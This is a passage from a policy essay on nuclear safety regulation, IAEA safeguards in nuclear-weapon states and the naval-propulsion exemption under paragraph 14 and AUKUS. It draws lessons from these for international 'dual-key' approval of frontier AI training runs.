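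Congress had tried to prevent this. In 2018, the department published an order that sharply limited the Board's access to contractors, as Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* recounts. The next year, lawmakers strengthened the Board's legal right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access" (U.S. Code, *Board recommendations*, 2023). But the Board cannot penalise the department for ignoring that right. It could issue a subpoena, but it would then need a court to enforce it against another part of the executive branch, and a Board with one member might not be able to reach that stage.

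The department's supervision was also under strain. The DNFSB (2026) noted that during a lapse in federal funding at the start of the 2026 fiscal year, the department sent home most of the weapons agency's federal staff while contractors continued nuclear operations. In August 2026 the department revised 46 of the directives that govern its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four more. It says the new versions hold contractors to account for results instead of procedure. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors had drafted any of the changes. Because the department regulates itself, it can loosen its rules without an independent regulator's approval.

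### Do regulators go easier on governments in general?

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, with unusual secrecy and urgency. The best evidence on more ordinary work comes from Konisky and Teodoro (2016), who compared how public and private facilities in the United States complied with two environmental laws in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. They expected public bodies to break the rules more often. A public manager has to win political support for higher charges or spending to cover the cost of compliance, while a company can often pass that cost on to its customers. Regulators also have less to gain from punishing a public body, because taxpayers pay the fine and the regulator cannot realistically shut off the local water supply.

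The air pollution analysis covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals between 2000 and 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The drinking water analysis covered all 4,277 utilities serving at least 10,000 people, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. The statistical models controlled for factors such as a facility's size and past violations, local poverty and the state it was in, so the results compare public facilities with otherwise similar private ones.

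| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
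| A financial penalty with the sanction | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The evidence that public bodies break rules more often is therefore stronger than the evidence that regulators let them off. But the difference in how often public and private bodies broke rules was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter. Something the models missed, rather than ownership, may also explain the difference, since governments often run the services that private firms find hardest to run profitably. Konisky warned against simple conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

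A more serious limit is that most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. Only 15 of the power plants were federal. State and federal officials can discipline a town's water utility much more easily than they can discipline the Pentagon, so these figures probably understate the problem for a national AI project.

They are still useful as a check on the earlier calculation, which assumed that a home regulator would stop 80% of unsafe private projects and no unsafe government ones. If it were instead 20% less likely to stop a government project, as with financial penalties, it would stop 64% of them. If the international body then missed one in five of the rest, about 7% of unsafe state-run projects would go ahead, compared with 4% of private ones. This is only a rough guide, because fining a polluter is not the same as refusing a training run. But it suggests that government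 ownership alone might weaken the home key only modestly. The weapons complex did much worse, probably because of the secrecy, the pressure to produce and the lack of any regulator that could refuse.

### When a government has been made to comply

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, shows that one federal body can regulate another. Its nuclear plants need licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as other companies' plants do. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its operating reactors because of safety and management problems. It needed the NRC's approval to restart them, and the first did not run again until 1988. Although the NRC was also part of the federal government, it had its own staff, the legal power to refuse approval and no responsibility for the region's electricity supply.

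In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) from completing the Tellico Dam because it threatened an endangered fish, but Congress exempted the dam the next year. Konisky and Teodoro cite this as an example of how a public agency can escape a rule through politics after losing in court. A defence ministry could presumably get such an exemption more easily than TVA did.

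Congress has also strengthened outside regulation of the complex. In April 1992 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past violations at a uranium plant, because the federal government had not clearly given up its immunity. Within six months Congress passed a law that let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous waste rules. After a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in 2014, New Mexico used its powers to levy penalties of $54 million, and the department eventually agreed to a settlement worth more than $70 million.

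A state regulator has an advantage over the Safety Board because the president does not appoint the regulator's head. But the regulator's authority depends largely on federal law. In June 2026 New Mexico's top environmental official warned that the Trump administration might curtail the state's oversight of federal facilities, especially Los Alamos, according to Raw Story's *Whistleblower sounds alarm as Trump moves to silence nuclear watchdogs* (2026).

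Britain went further in 1997, when it began requiring civilian licences for its nuclear weapons factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can withhold consent for certain activities there and prosecute the operator. A prosecution over an electrical accident led to a £1 million fine in 2018. Weapon design is outside the office's remit, and a regulator inside the defence ministry handles some of the remaining risks. Even so, the arrangement is good evidence that a civilian body can hold a home key over secret military work. Its staff need security clearances and the legal power to refuse, both of which a government can provide.

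Most of these cases involved penalties or delays to particular facilities. None involved a regulator blocking a weapon that the country's leaders believed they urgently needed, and a frontier training run might become much more like such a weapon. The evidence that a strong home key works is therefore better for safety at a project's sites than for the decision to have the project.

### Private reactors that changed regulators

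A private company can also move out of a regulator's reach by finding a different government sponsor. Executive Order 14301, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, told the Energy Department to start a pilot programme for test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of having three working by 4 July 2026. Private companies would design, build and pay for the reactors, but the department, rather than the NRC, would authorise them. As Power Magazine explains, the legal basis is the old exemption for work under contract with the government.

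Congress had written that exemption for an agency that hired contractors to do its own work. In the pilot, the reactors are the companies' own projects, which they hope to turn into commercial products. Their contracts with the department change who reviews the reactors but do little to change their purpose. Under the list in the U.S. Code, even a department reactor needs an NRC licence if its purpose is to demonstrate that the design is suitable for commercial use. The pilot therefore depends on treating the reactors as research, although a successful research reactor is also likely to help its maker sell the design.

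The programme met its deadline. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that Antares Nuclear's reactor in Idaho was the first to start, on 4 June 2026. Valar Atomics followed two weeks later in Utah with what the Department of Energy (2026) called its first authorised reactor outside a national laboratory. Valar had joined a lawsuit against the NRC the year before, arguing that small reactors should not need an NRC licence. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026), two more reactors had started by 4 July, one of them under a related scheme, and a fifth, built by Oklo at its own site in Texas, started in August.

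All this was quick, but it is weak evidence that the department's reviews are sound. In the first four tests, which were at "zero power", the reactors sustained a chain reaction while producing almost no heat. Sustained operation at high power raises harder safety questions, and Antares's test was meant to prepare for reactors that would generate electricity from 2027. The department was also promoting the reactors as it reviewed them, a combination of roles that Congress had tried to end in 1974. When the fourth reactor started, the Department of Energy (2026) celebrated "yet another win for the American nuclear energy renaissance".

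The civilian regulator, the NRC, had already turned down Oklo's application for a small power plant called Aurora in Idaho. It did so in January 2022 because the company had not supplied enough safety information, though Oklo was free to apply again. In June 2026 an Energy Department office approved the preliminary safety analysis for the first Aurora plant, according to Nuclear News' *The deadline arrives* (2026). Oklo was making progress with one federal reviewer after failing with another, although the design had grown considerably in between, so the department was not simply approving what the NRC had refused.

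The NRC still has a role because the Energy Department cannot license commercial reactors. Several companies in the pilot expected to start applying to the NRC later in 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone*. But another of the May 2025 orders told the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had tested. On that route, the NRC is to focus on risks from the new commercial use and not reopen those that the testing department has already addressed. Early approval from a department that backs a design could therefore narrow the later civilian review. The NRC was also rewriting its own rules under the same order, with 27 rulemakings in progress by September 2026, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

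The military route is slower. A third order required the Army to have a reactor running at a base in the United States by the end of September 2028. The Atomic Energy Act exempts the Defense Department's reactors from civilian licensing too.

An AI company facing a strict home regulator could try the same move by putting its next training run under a defence contract. This would be easier than it was for the reactor companies, which had to build at a particular site, because the run could stay in the same data centre. If the civilian regulator then had to accept the defence sponsor's tests, the company could sell the model commercially without a full civilian review of the original run.

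## Inspections in nuclear-weapon states

The regulators that have policed American nuclear work, with or without the power to refuse approval, have all been American. Foreign inspectors have played a much smaller part. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exempts five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) from the IAEA inspections that all other members must accept. All five have since invited inspectors in, but each decides which sites they may see and when they must leave.

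### What Article III requires, and of whom

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states may not help others to get nuclear weapons, but the treaty does not forbid them to have their own. Every other member promises never to make or acquire any.

To check that promise, Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept inspection of all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that the IAEA can detect any diversion to weapons. A separate provision covers fuel for naval reactors. The article does not require nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections and restricts only their exports. Like all members, they may supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the IAEA will safeguard it there.

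Under these comprehensive safeguards, a state first declares the type and quantity of its nuclear material, and the IAEA then checks that the declaration is correct and complete, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. Inspectors mostly do accounting, comparing a plant's records with their own measurements. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at sites it had not declared, while inspectors visited only the declared ones. Since 1997 the IAEA has therefore asked states to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors access to other locations and lets them take environmental samples.

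If a state has both agreements and the IAEA finds no warning signs, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024, but it has never been able to do so for any of the five nuclear-weapon states.

### The quarrel of 1967

While governments were still negotiating the treaty, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to these unequal duties, mainly on commercial grounds. They were building nuclear industries to compete with American and British ones, and they feared that inspections would disrupt their plants and that inspectors would learn trade secrets from their buildings and records. Competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither problem. Negotiators tried but failed to agree on wording that would extend inspections to those states. By late 1967 the dispute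 had become a serious obstacle to winning over the main industrial countries, according to the history in the State Department Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*.

On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once inspections under the treaty had begun. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The State Department credits the two offers with persuading key industrial countries to accept the treaty. This is a government's account of its own diplomacy, but West Germany and Japan also publicly stressed the offers' importance.

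The offers only partly addressed the grievance. An American fuel manufacturer might now have inspectors in its factory, as a Japanese one would, so the commercial handicap was smaller. But Japan would be legally required to accept inspections, while the United States was accepting them voluntarily, on terms it could set itself.

Cost soon reduced the offers further. In 1970 and 1971, a committee of nearly 50 governments worked out how safeguards would operate. It found that the United States and Britain had as many eligible facilities as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined, so inspecting them all would double the IAEA's safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only for American and British plants that had an advanced design or were sensitive for international competition, with lighter treatment for the rest. Italy, Japan and West Germany supported the idea. They had little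 reason to want more, because everyone already knew that the United States was making bombs. They wanted their competitors to carry a comparable burden, and inspecting a selection of plants would achieve that.

### How the American agreement works

The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in November 1977 that came into force in December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's offer. Its purpose, as stated in the preamble, differs from that of the agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states. It is meant to show those states that inspections will not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

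The US government lists the facilities that are not associated with activities of "direct national security significance", and only these are eligible for inspection. The exemption is self-judging because the government alone decides which facilities qualify. Either side can take a dispute about the agreement's meaning to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding, but they would probably have little to rule on because the government may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". The first list contained more than 200 facilities, including some that belonged to the Department of Energy.

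The IAEA alone then decides which of the eligible facilities to inspect, although it must take care not to burden one American company more than a similar competitor. Inspectors follow the same procedures as they would at a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state. The US government can reject individual inspectors, and it can have them study especially sensitive design information on American premises so that the documents never leave the country. A protocol to the agreement adds a lighter tier, in which a facility sends the IAEA its accounts and design information but has no routine inspections.

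The government can also end an inspection arrangement in two ways. It may move nuclear material from an inspected facility to one that is not on the list, including a weapons plant, as long as it tells the IAEA beforehand. Safeguards on the material stop when it leaves. The government may instead take the whole facility off the list at any time. It normally has to give advance notice of the date and of the material inside, but not in "exceptional circumstances". The IAEA cannot veto either step.

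Very little therefore counts as a breach. Inspectors look for material that leaves without the required notice. If the government notifies the IAEA before sending plutonium from a listed store to a warhead factory, it has complied with the agreement.

#### What inspectors have seen

The IAEA used its right of selection sparingly. In 1981 it chose two commercial reactors and a fuel factory, and about every two years until 1988 it switched to two other reactors and a different fuel factory. Its most demanding work was at the Portsmouth centrifuge plant in Ohio, which the Department of Energy was building to enrich uranium. Between August 1983 and July 1985, inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls. Centrifuges can also produce uranium for bombs, so states guard the technology closely. The visits stopped because the department cancelled the project.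 They are good evidence that a nuclear-weapon state can admit foreigners to very sensitive civilian technology when it wants to.

In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would also accept IAEA safeguards on material it no longer needed for defence. Inspectors then began checking highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 weapons plant and plutonium at Hanford in Washington state. The IAEA has therefore worked inside the American weapons complex, but only on material the government had declared surplus.

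According to the NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* page, last updated in December 2020, more than 250 facilities with NRC licences had been on the eligible list at some point. Inspectors had visited only twelve of them since 1980, fewer than one in twenty, and four were reporting their nuclear material accounts to the IAEA at the time of the update. These figures exclude the Department of Energy's own sites.

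The United States offered its civilian nuclear industry for inspection, and the IAEA declined to inspect most of it, so it would be unfair to blame American obstruction for how little was inspected. The agency's regular budget for nuclear verification was only about €162 million in 2023, and it had better uses for the money than confirming that American power stations were being used for civilian purposes.

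### The other four offers

Britain's offer resembles the American one. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's page *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, it covers the civil nuclear fuel cycle, and the regulator sends the IAEA accounts and basic design information for every facility on offer, whether or not the IAEA has selected it. Britain may also remove a facility or withdraw material for national security reasons.

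France offers the IAEA a narrower selection. In 2024 it had 17 facilities open to regular inspection, and the IAEA chose three: the La Hague plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, the Georges Besse enrichment plant, and a factory at Marcoule that turns recycled plutonium into new fuel. Inspectors spent 61 person-days there over ten visits, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, a yearly Japanese review of nuclear arms control.

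But France is also bound by treaty to accept much wider inspections by Euratom, the European nuclear community, which cover all its civilian nuclear material. This shows that a nuclear-weapon state can submit its whole civilian industry to a body outside its government's control, although Euratom's rules exclude material for defence. Britain had the same duty until it left the European Union.

*IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (Hiroshima for Global Peace, 2024) explains that, of the nuclear-weapon states, China and Russia let the IAEA do the least. Under their additional protocols, they provide information but do not allow "complementary access" visits, in which inspectors follow up a question at a place outside the routine inspections. The American protocol is closest to what non-nuclear-weapon states accept, though it too excludes activities of direct national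 security significance.

The latest published list of facilities under safeguards in the five states covers 2024:

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | No |
| France | 1 fuel factory, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 store | No |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | Limited |
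| United States | 1 store | Similar to non-nuclear-weapon states, except for national security |

The total is ten, and the list for 2022 had the same kinds of facility in each country. A summary by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) also gives ten for both 2023 and 2024. Worldwide, the IAEA checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, so the five states account for less than 1% of them. None of the more than 90 power reactors in the United States is on the list.

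India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT. In 2024, India had 16 facilities under safeguards and Pakistan had ten, the same number as the five recognised nuclear powers combined. India's and Pakistan's agreements with the IAEA, like Israel's, name particular facilities and materials and permanently forbid their use for any military purpose. A country can therefore keep a weapons programme outside inspection while binding specified civilian facilities to peaceful use. The five recognised powers' voluntary offers contain no such permanent commitment.

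### What the yearly conclusion covers

The IAEA chooses which facilities to inspect in these five states for reasons other than the risk of diversion, and its *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) gives three. Inspecting a site may satisfy obligations that the state has under other agreements, or give inspectors useful experience with new methods and equipment. It may also save money, because checking nuclear material before a nuclear-weapon state exports it can reduce the work needed in the country that receives it. Information that the five states provide under their additional protocols can also help the IAEA check what other states have declared.

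For 2024 the IAEA concluded only that the safeguarded material in selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A government that moved material into its weapons programme and gave proper notice would therefore receive the same conclusion as one that had moved nothing.

In its statement for 2023, the IAEA added that no material had been withdrawn from the selected facilities in France, Russia and Britain. This implies that China and the United States did withdraw some, but the IAEA did not give the amount or destination. A state may have many reasons to move material, so a withdrawal does not show that the material went into weapons.

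The conclusion is also limited to the ten facilities. The IAEA acknowledges that it does not have access to all nuclear facilities in these countries. It can vouch for all the nuclear material in Japan, but in the United States only for the contents of one store.

### The price of a treaty, or a lasting privilege

Defenders of the exemption argue that there would have been no treaty without it. All five nuclear-weapon states had tested weapons by 1967, and the Soviet Union had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory. None of the five was likely to open its warhead plants to inspectors from countries it was trying to deter. In return for exempting those plants, the world got a treaty that almost every country has joined. By the end of 2024, comprehensive safeguards agreements were in force in 182 states. Only four other countries have nuclear weapons today. Three never joined the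 NPT, and the fourth, North Korea, announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because American security guarantees also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build them.

This is convincing for weapons plants but less so for civilian ones. The United States and Britain were prepared to open almost all their civilian facilities, so a binding duty to do so would not have exposed many secrets. The NPT nevertheless exempted all nuclear activities in five countries, although national security required exempting only some of them. A more practical defence is that inspecting a nuclear power's civilian reactors achieves little, because the country can make bomb material elsewhere. The IAEA's choices suggest that it agrees. This justifies spending inspectors' time in other countries, but it does not explain why the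 rules should be unequal.

Critics object that the bargain became permanent while the promises behind it went unfulfilled. In Article VI of the NPT, all members undertook to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which non-nuclear members could have demanded better terms, but its indefinite extension in 1995 removed most of that leverage. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and all five nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals, as the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace records. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) noted growing frustration among non-nuclear members at a treaty meeting in 2024.

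The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, called on the nuclear-weapon states in 2023 and 2025 to accept comprehensive safeguards, which the NPT does not require of them.

The inequality has probably weakened inspections elsewhere too. Brazil, which has no additional protocol, told a treaty meeting in 2025 that signing one was a sovereign choice. It pointed to a text agreed in 2010 under which comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should become universal once nuclear weapons have been eliminated. At the same meeting, Iran called it unacceptable to demand more from non-nuclear-weapon states. In 2024, 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had no additional protocol in force. Without one, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that a state has no secret nuclear work. Some of these governments would surely have resisted anyway, and Iran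 has had its own reasons to limit inspections. But the exemption gives them a respectable argument that the five exempt states cannot easily answer.

The exclusion of military sites was probably unavoidable in 1968. The later chemical weapons treaty opens its members' military sites to inspection, but it also bans the weapons for all of them. The other concessions are harder to defend. The United States gave no outsider a say in what national security covers, and it kept the right to take any facility off the list. The NPT also did not require the exemption to shrink as circumstances changed. The nuclear-weapon states might have refused these conditions too, but the offers Johnson and the British made suggest there was some room to ask for more.

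### Leading states in an AI treaty

The countries with the most advanced AI could strike a similar bargain by making their own exemption a condition of joining a treaty. The international body would then review training runs in countries that are behind, but not in the United States and China, whose runs matter most. A list of data centres eligible for inspection, like the American list of nuclear facilities, would help a little, but a government could take a data centre off the list shortly before a frontier run began there. AI companies in other countries would complain much as Japanese and European firms did in 1967, because they would have to wait for foreign approval while their strongest competitors went ahead.

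The parallel fails because the NPT and dual-key approval have different purposes. The NPT was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five states that had them, not to review those states' own weapons work. Exempting them was unequal, but the treaty could still serve its main purpose. Dual-key approval is meant to stop unsafe training runs wherever they take place, and a run does not become safer because the country behind it is ahead. Exempting the leading countries would exclude most of the runs that the second key was supposed to check.

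It would also be much harder to identify the leading states. The NPT could separate its two classes of member by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before a set date, and a nuclear explosion is difficult to hide or dispute. AI has no comparable test, and the frontier moves quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a country whose biggest run is a twenty-fifth the size of the current record is only two years behind. A fixed list of exempt states could soon omit some countries at the frontier and include others that had fallen behind.

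## Nuclear submarines and the pause in safeguards

The five nuclear-weapon states can build nuclear-powered submarines without consulting the IAEA. Other NPT members may lawfully take uranium out of ordinary safeguards to fuel a submarine, but only through a procedure that involves the agency. No state has yet completed that procedure. Australia, Brazil and South Korea are discussing it with the IAEA, and their talks are the best available evidence of what happens when a state wants a defence exemption but must first settle the terms with an outside body.

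### Why the treaty leaves room for submarines

The NPT bans only nuclear explosives and requires inspections only of "peaceful nuclear activities", so neither rule covers a submarine's reactor, which is military equipment but not a bomb. Mayhew (2023), in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, concludes from the treaty and the IAEA's archives that such reactors are lawful however highly enriched their fuel is and whether the state makes or imports it. The treaty's export rule has the same gap, because it requires IAEA safeguards only on material supplied for peaceful purposes.

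The gap was deliberate. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, traces it mainly to Italy and West Germany, which intervened on the point during the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968. Rauf, who used to coordinate verification policy at the IAEA, adds that both countries were instrumental in writing a procedure for military uses into the agency's model safeguards agreement.

The committee that drafted the model agreement in 1970 and 1971 started from a note by the IAEA's Director General that would have required the agency's Board of Governors to approve each exemption. According to Mayhew, the governments on the committee argued against this. They wanted exemptions to go through quickly, since the NPT did not forbid the activity, and they did not want any member to be able to block another's submarine because it disliked the idea. The final text did not include the requirement.

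### Paragraph 14, clause by clause

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which officials usually call INFCIRC/153, is the model for all comprehensive safeguards agreements. Paragraph 14 allows a pause in safeguards, though it never mentions submarines. It applies when a state "intends to exercise its discretion" to take material that would otherwise be under safeguards and use it in a nuclear activity that does not require them.

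The state must first tell the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the military use will not break an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. This condition has some effect because suppliers often demand such a promise. American law requires one in ordinary civil nuclear agreements, so South Korea could not fuel a submarine with uranium bought for its power stations under such an agreement unless the United States accepted new terms. The state must also make clear that it will not use the material to produce nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are off.

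The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that suspends safeguards "only while the nuclear material is in such an activity". The arrangement must identify the period or circumstances of the suspension, but only "to the extent possible", and the suspension has no maximum length. A reactor core that lasts 33 years could stay outside safeguards for that whole time. Under ordinary safeguards, the IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of fresh, highly enriched uranium within about a month.

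Paragraph 14 also leaves open where the military activity begins. Uranium passes through an enrichment plant and a fuel factory, and may spend months in storage, before it reaches a reactor. A government could argue that a factory making only naval fuel is part of the military activity. The IAEA could reply that making fuel is the same work whoever uses it. The answer matters because loose uranium in a factory is far easier to divert than uranium in a reactor at sea.

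During the suspension, the state must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country, and of any exports. Because these are national totals, the state need not reveal what each submarine holds. The paragraph entitles the IAEA only to "be kept informed" of the figures, not to check them, although Rauf reads it as authority to verify them. Inspectors have a clearer right to verify material before the suspension begins and after it ends, when ordinary safeguards apply.

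Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity. Retiring the submarine does not by itself restart them, so a navy that kept its used reactor cores in a military store could claim that they had never gone back to peaceful use.

The final clause requires the IAEA's agreement to every arrangement, which resembles a second key, but it limits what that agreement can cover. The agency must agree "as promptly as possible", and its agreement may concern only timing, procedures, reporting and the like. The agency does not approve the military activity itself or receive classified information about it, and it has no say in how the state uses the material there. The IAEA can therefore hold out for more frequent reports or a clearer end date, but it cannot refuse because it objects to the submarine itself. If it asked whether a reactor needed as much uranium as the navy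 had withdrawn, the state could probably decline to answer.

The IAEA model provides for the same binding arbitration of disputes about the agreement as the American agreement does. The Board can also separately report a state, ultimately to the UN Security Council, when the agency cannot verify that material which should be under safeguards has stayed out of weapons. A state with a valid arrangement would presumably reply that its submarine fuel does not have to be under safeguards. Nobody has had to test either route for a submarine.

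### How much bomb material a submarine carries

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. Enrichment raises that share, usually to less than 5% for power stations. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, puts the enrichment of the fuel planned for Australia's submarines at about 93% to 97.3%, which is weapons-grade. Navies like such fuel because a compact core can power a submarine for its whole life, but it could also be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

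The IAEA measures the risk in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the conversion is

significant quantities = (kilograms of uranium × share that is uranium-235) ÷ 25.

No government has published how much uranium a submarine core holds. Outside estimates run from roughly 200 kg to 500 kg, which at 93% enrichment gives the following totals:

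| Uranium per submarine | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities per submarine | Significant quantities in eight submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 186 kg | 7.4 | 60 |
| 500 kg | 465 kg | 18.6 | 149 |

At 97.3% enrichment, the higher estimate would come to 156 for the fleet of eight that Australia plans.

In November 2025, Rauf wrote of "tens of thousands" of kilograms for the Australian programme, but three months later put the combined total for Australia, Brazil and South Korea at "several thousands". The later figure is much more plausible, because even 10,000 kg divided among eight submarines would be 1,250 kg each, two and a half times the higher estimate in the table.

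Fuel enriched to less than 20% is less worrying. Its significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the state would have to enrich it further before it could make a bomb. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19% contains 190 kg of uranium-235, or about two and a half significant quantities.

A government that wanted a bomb would probably do better to declare more uranium for the navy than the reactors need, and keep the difference, than to dismantle a working submarine, which its allies and its own sailors would notice. At 93% enrichment, one significant quantity is about 27 kg of uranium, less than 1% of the 4,000 kg in the larger version of the fleet. Inspectors who received only national totals and knew nothing about the reactor's design would have little chance of spotting a surplus that small.

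### Canada and Brazil

Canada nearly became the first country to use paragraph 14. In 1987 its government announced plans to buy ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines, partly to patrol the Arctic. It considered a French design that ran on low-enriched uranium and a British one that ran on highly enriched uranium. Rauf was already a critic, and published a study, *Opening Pandora's Box?*, with Marie-France Desjardins in 1988. The government cancelled the purchase in 1989, mainly because of its cost. The IAEA never had to agree to anything, so the episode set no precedent, but it shows that a country with no apparent interest in nuclear weapons may want the exemption.

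Brazil has been trying to build a nuclear submarine since the late 1970s. According to Rauf, it has had German help with enrichment and French help with building submarines, but it relies on its own reactor and low-enriched fuel. Its safeguards agreement, which also covers Argentina and the two countries' joint inspection agency, has its own version of paragraph 14. Unlike the IAEA's model, this version names submarines and their prototypes. It also refers to "special procedures" where the model provides for not applying safeguards, which gives the IAEA a better basis to request some continued monitoring.

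Brazil opened talks on these procedures in December 2021. They cover the design of a prototype reactor on land, the fuel for the prototype and the submarine, and equipment for checking that fuel. Rauf expects each submarine to need refuelling at least three times. This would give inspectors regular chances to check the fuel against Brazil's declarations, but it would also move uranium from a sealed reactor to a workshop each time.

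Brazil's fuel is much less dangerous than Australia's will be, but Brazil has more of the technology needed to misuse it, so the risk can't be judged by enrichment level alone. Brazil enriches uranium at home and has no additional protocol. Its enrichment plants are under safeguards, but it restricts what inspectors may see of them.

### AUKUS

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in September 2021. Its first project is to replace Australia's six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons. Australia expects to get American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and then build a new class based on a British design, with the first ready in the early 2040s. Australia would be the first non-nuclear-weapon state to receive weapons-grade uranium for a submarine.

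The three governments wrote most of their reassurances into a treaty, the *Agreement among the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024). The United States or the United Kingdom will supply the uranium inside "complete, welded Power Units". Australia may not enrich or reprocess this uranium, use it for a nuclear explosive, or alter it in any other way without both suppliers' written consent. It may not enrich uranium, make fuel or reprocess used fuel for naval propulsion. If it materially breaches the NPT, its safeguards agreements or its arrangement under Article 14 (Australia's version of paragraph 14), the suppliers can demand the return of everything they have sent.

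Australia would face substantial barriers to making a bomb from its submarine fuel. It would have to disable a submarine, cut open the reactor and extract the uranium in a chemical plant it does not have. Inspectors can look for such a plant even if they cannot look inside the submarine. *Agenda item 11* (Fox, 2026), a statement by Australia's representative to the IAEA Board in June, reports that the agency already visits locations connected with the programme and takes environmental samples there, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

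Rauf asks whether Australia could later reverse its commitments. Any of the three countries can leave the treaty with a year's notice, but the main restrictions on material already delivered would continue. The ban on Australian enrichment covers only material received under the treaty and work for naval propulsion. Domestic law prevents Australia from enriching uranium for power stations, and its parliament could change that law.

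Welding the units makes the fuel hard to steal but also hard for inspectors to measure. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office text commits the three governments to protect naval reactor secrets "from disclosure to the IAEA", although they must let Australia provide the other information and access it owes the agency. Inspectors may have to accept the supplier's figure for the uranium inside each unit or find a way to confirm it without learning the core's design. Rauf suggests cameras and tamper-evident seals from the fuel factory onwards, and ultrasonic or radiographic checks in port. However, the factories are in nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA could work there only if those states let it.

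When a submarine retires, its fuel will still be highly enriched. Rauf expects the used units to go back to the United States or the United Kingdom, but the treaty makes Australia responsible for storing and disposing of the fuel. Australia could therefore hold enough uranium for many bombs long after its submarines stop sailing, and the Article 14 arrangement will need to specify when safeguards on that uranium resume.

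#### The talks and who has to approve the result

Australia formally asked the IAEA in March 2023 to begin negotiating an arrangement. Under the treaty, Australia's partners cannot transfer any nuclear material until that arrangement is in place. This gives the IAEA some leverage, though the pressure to agree will grow as the first delivery approaches.

The talks have been slow and technical. Fox (2026), in *Agenda item 10*, told the Board in March that they covered the layout of new sites, how inspectors would divide the sites into areas for accounting, and how to design facilities for easier inspection. Fox gave a similar list in June, after another round in Australia. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) shows that by September the two sides still had no agreement to send to the Board. The Board returned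 to the subject at a closed meeting from 18 to 20 November. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Сессия Совета управляющих МАГАТЭ начнется в Вене в среду* (2026) that the agenda had separate items on naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea, and another on AUKUS transfers.

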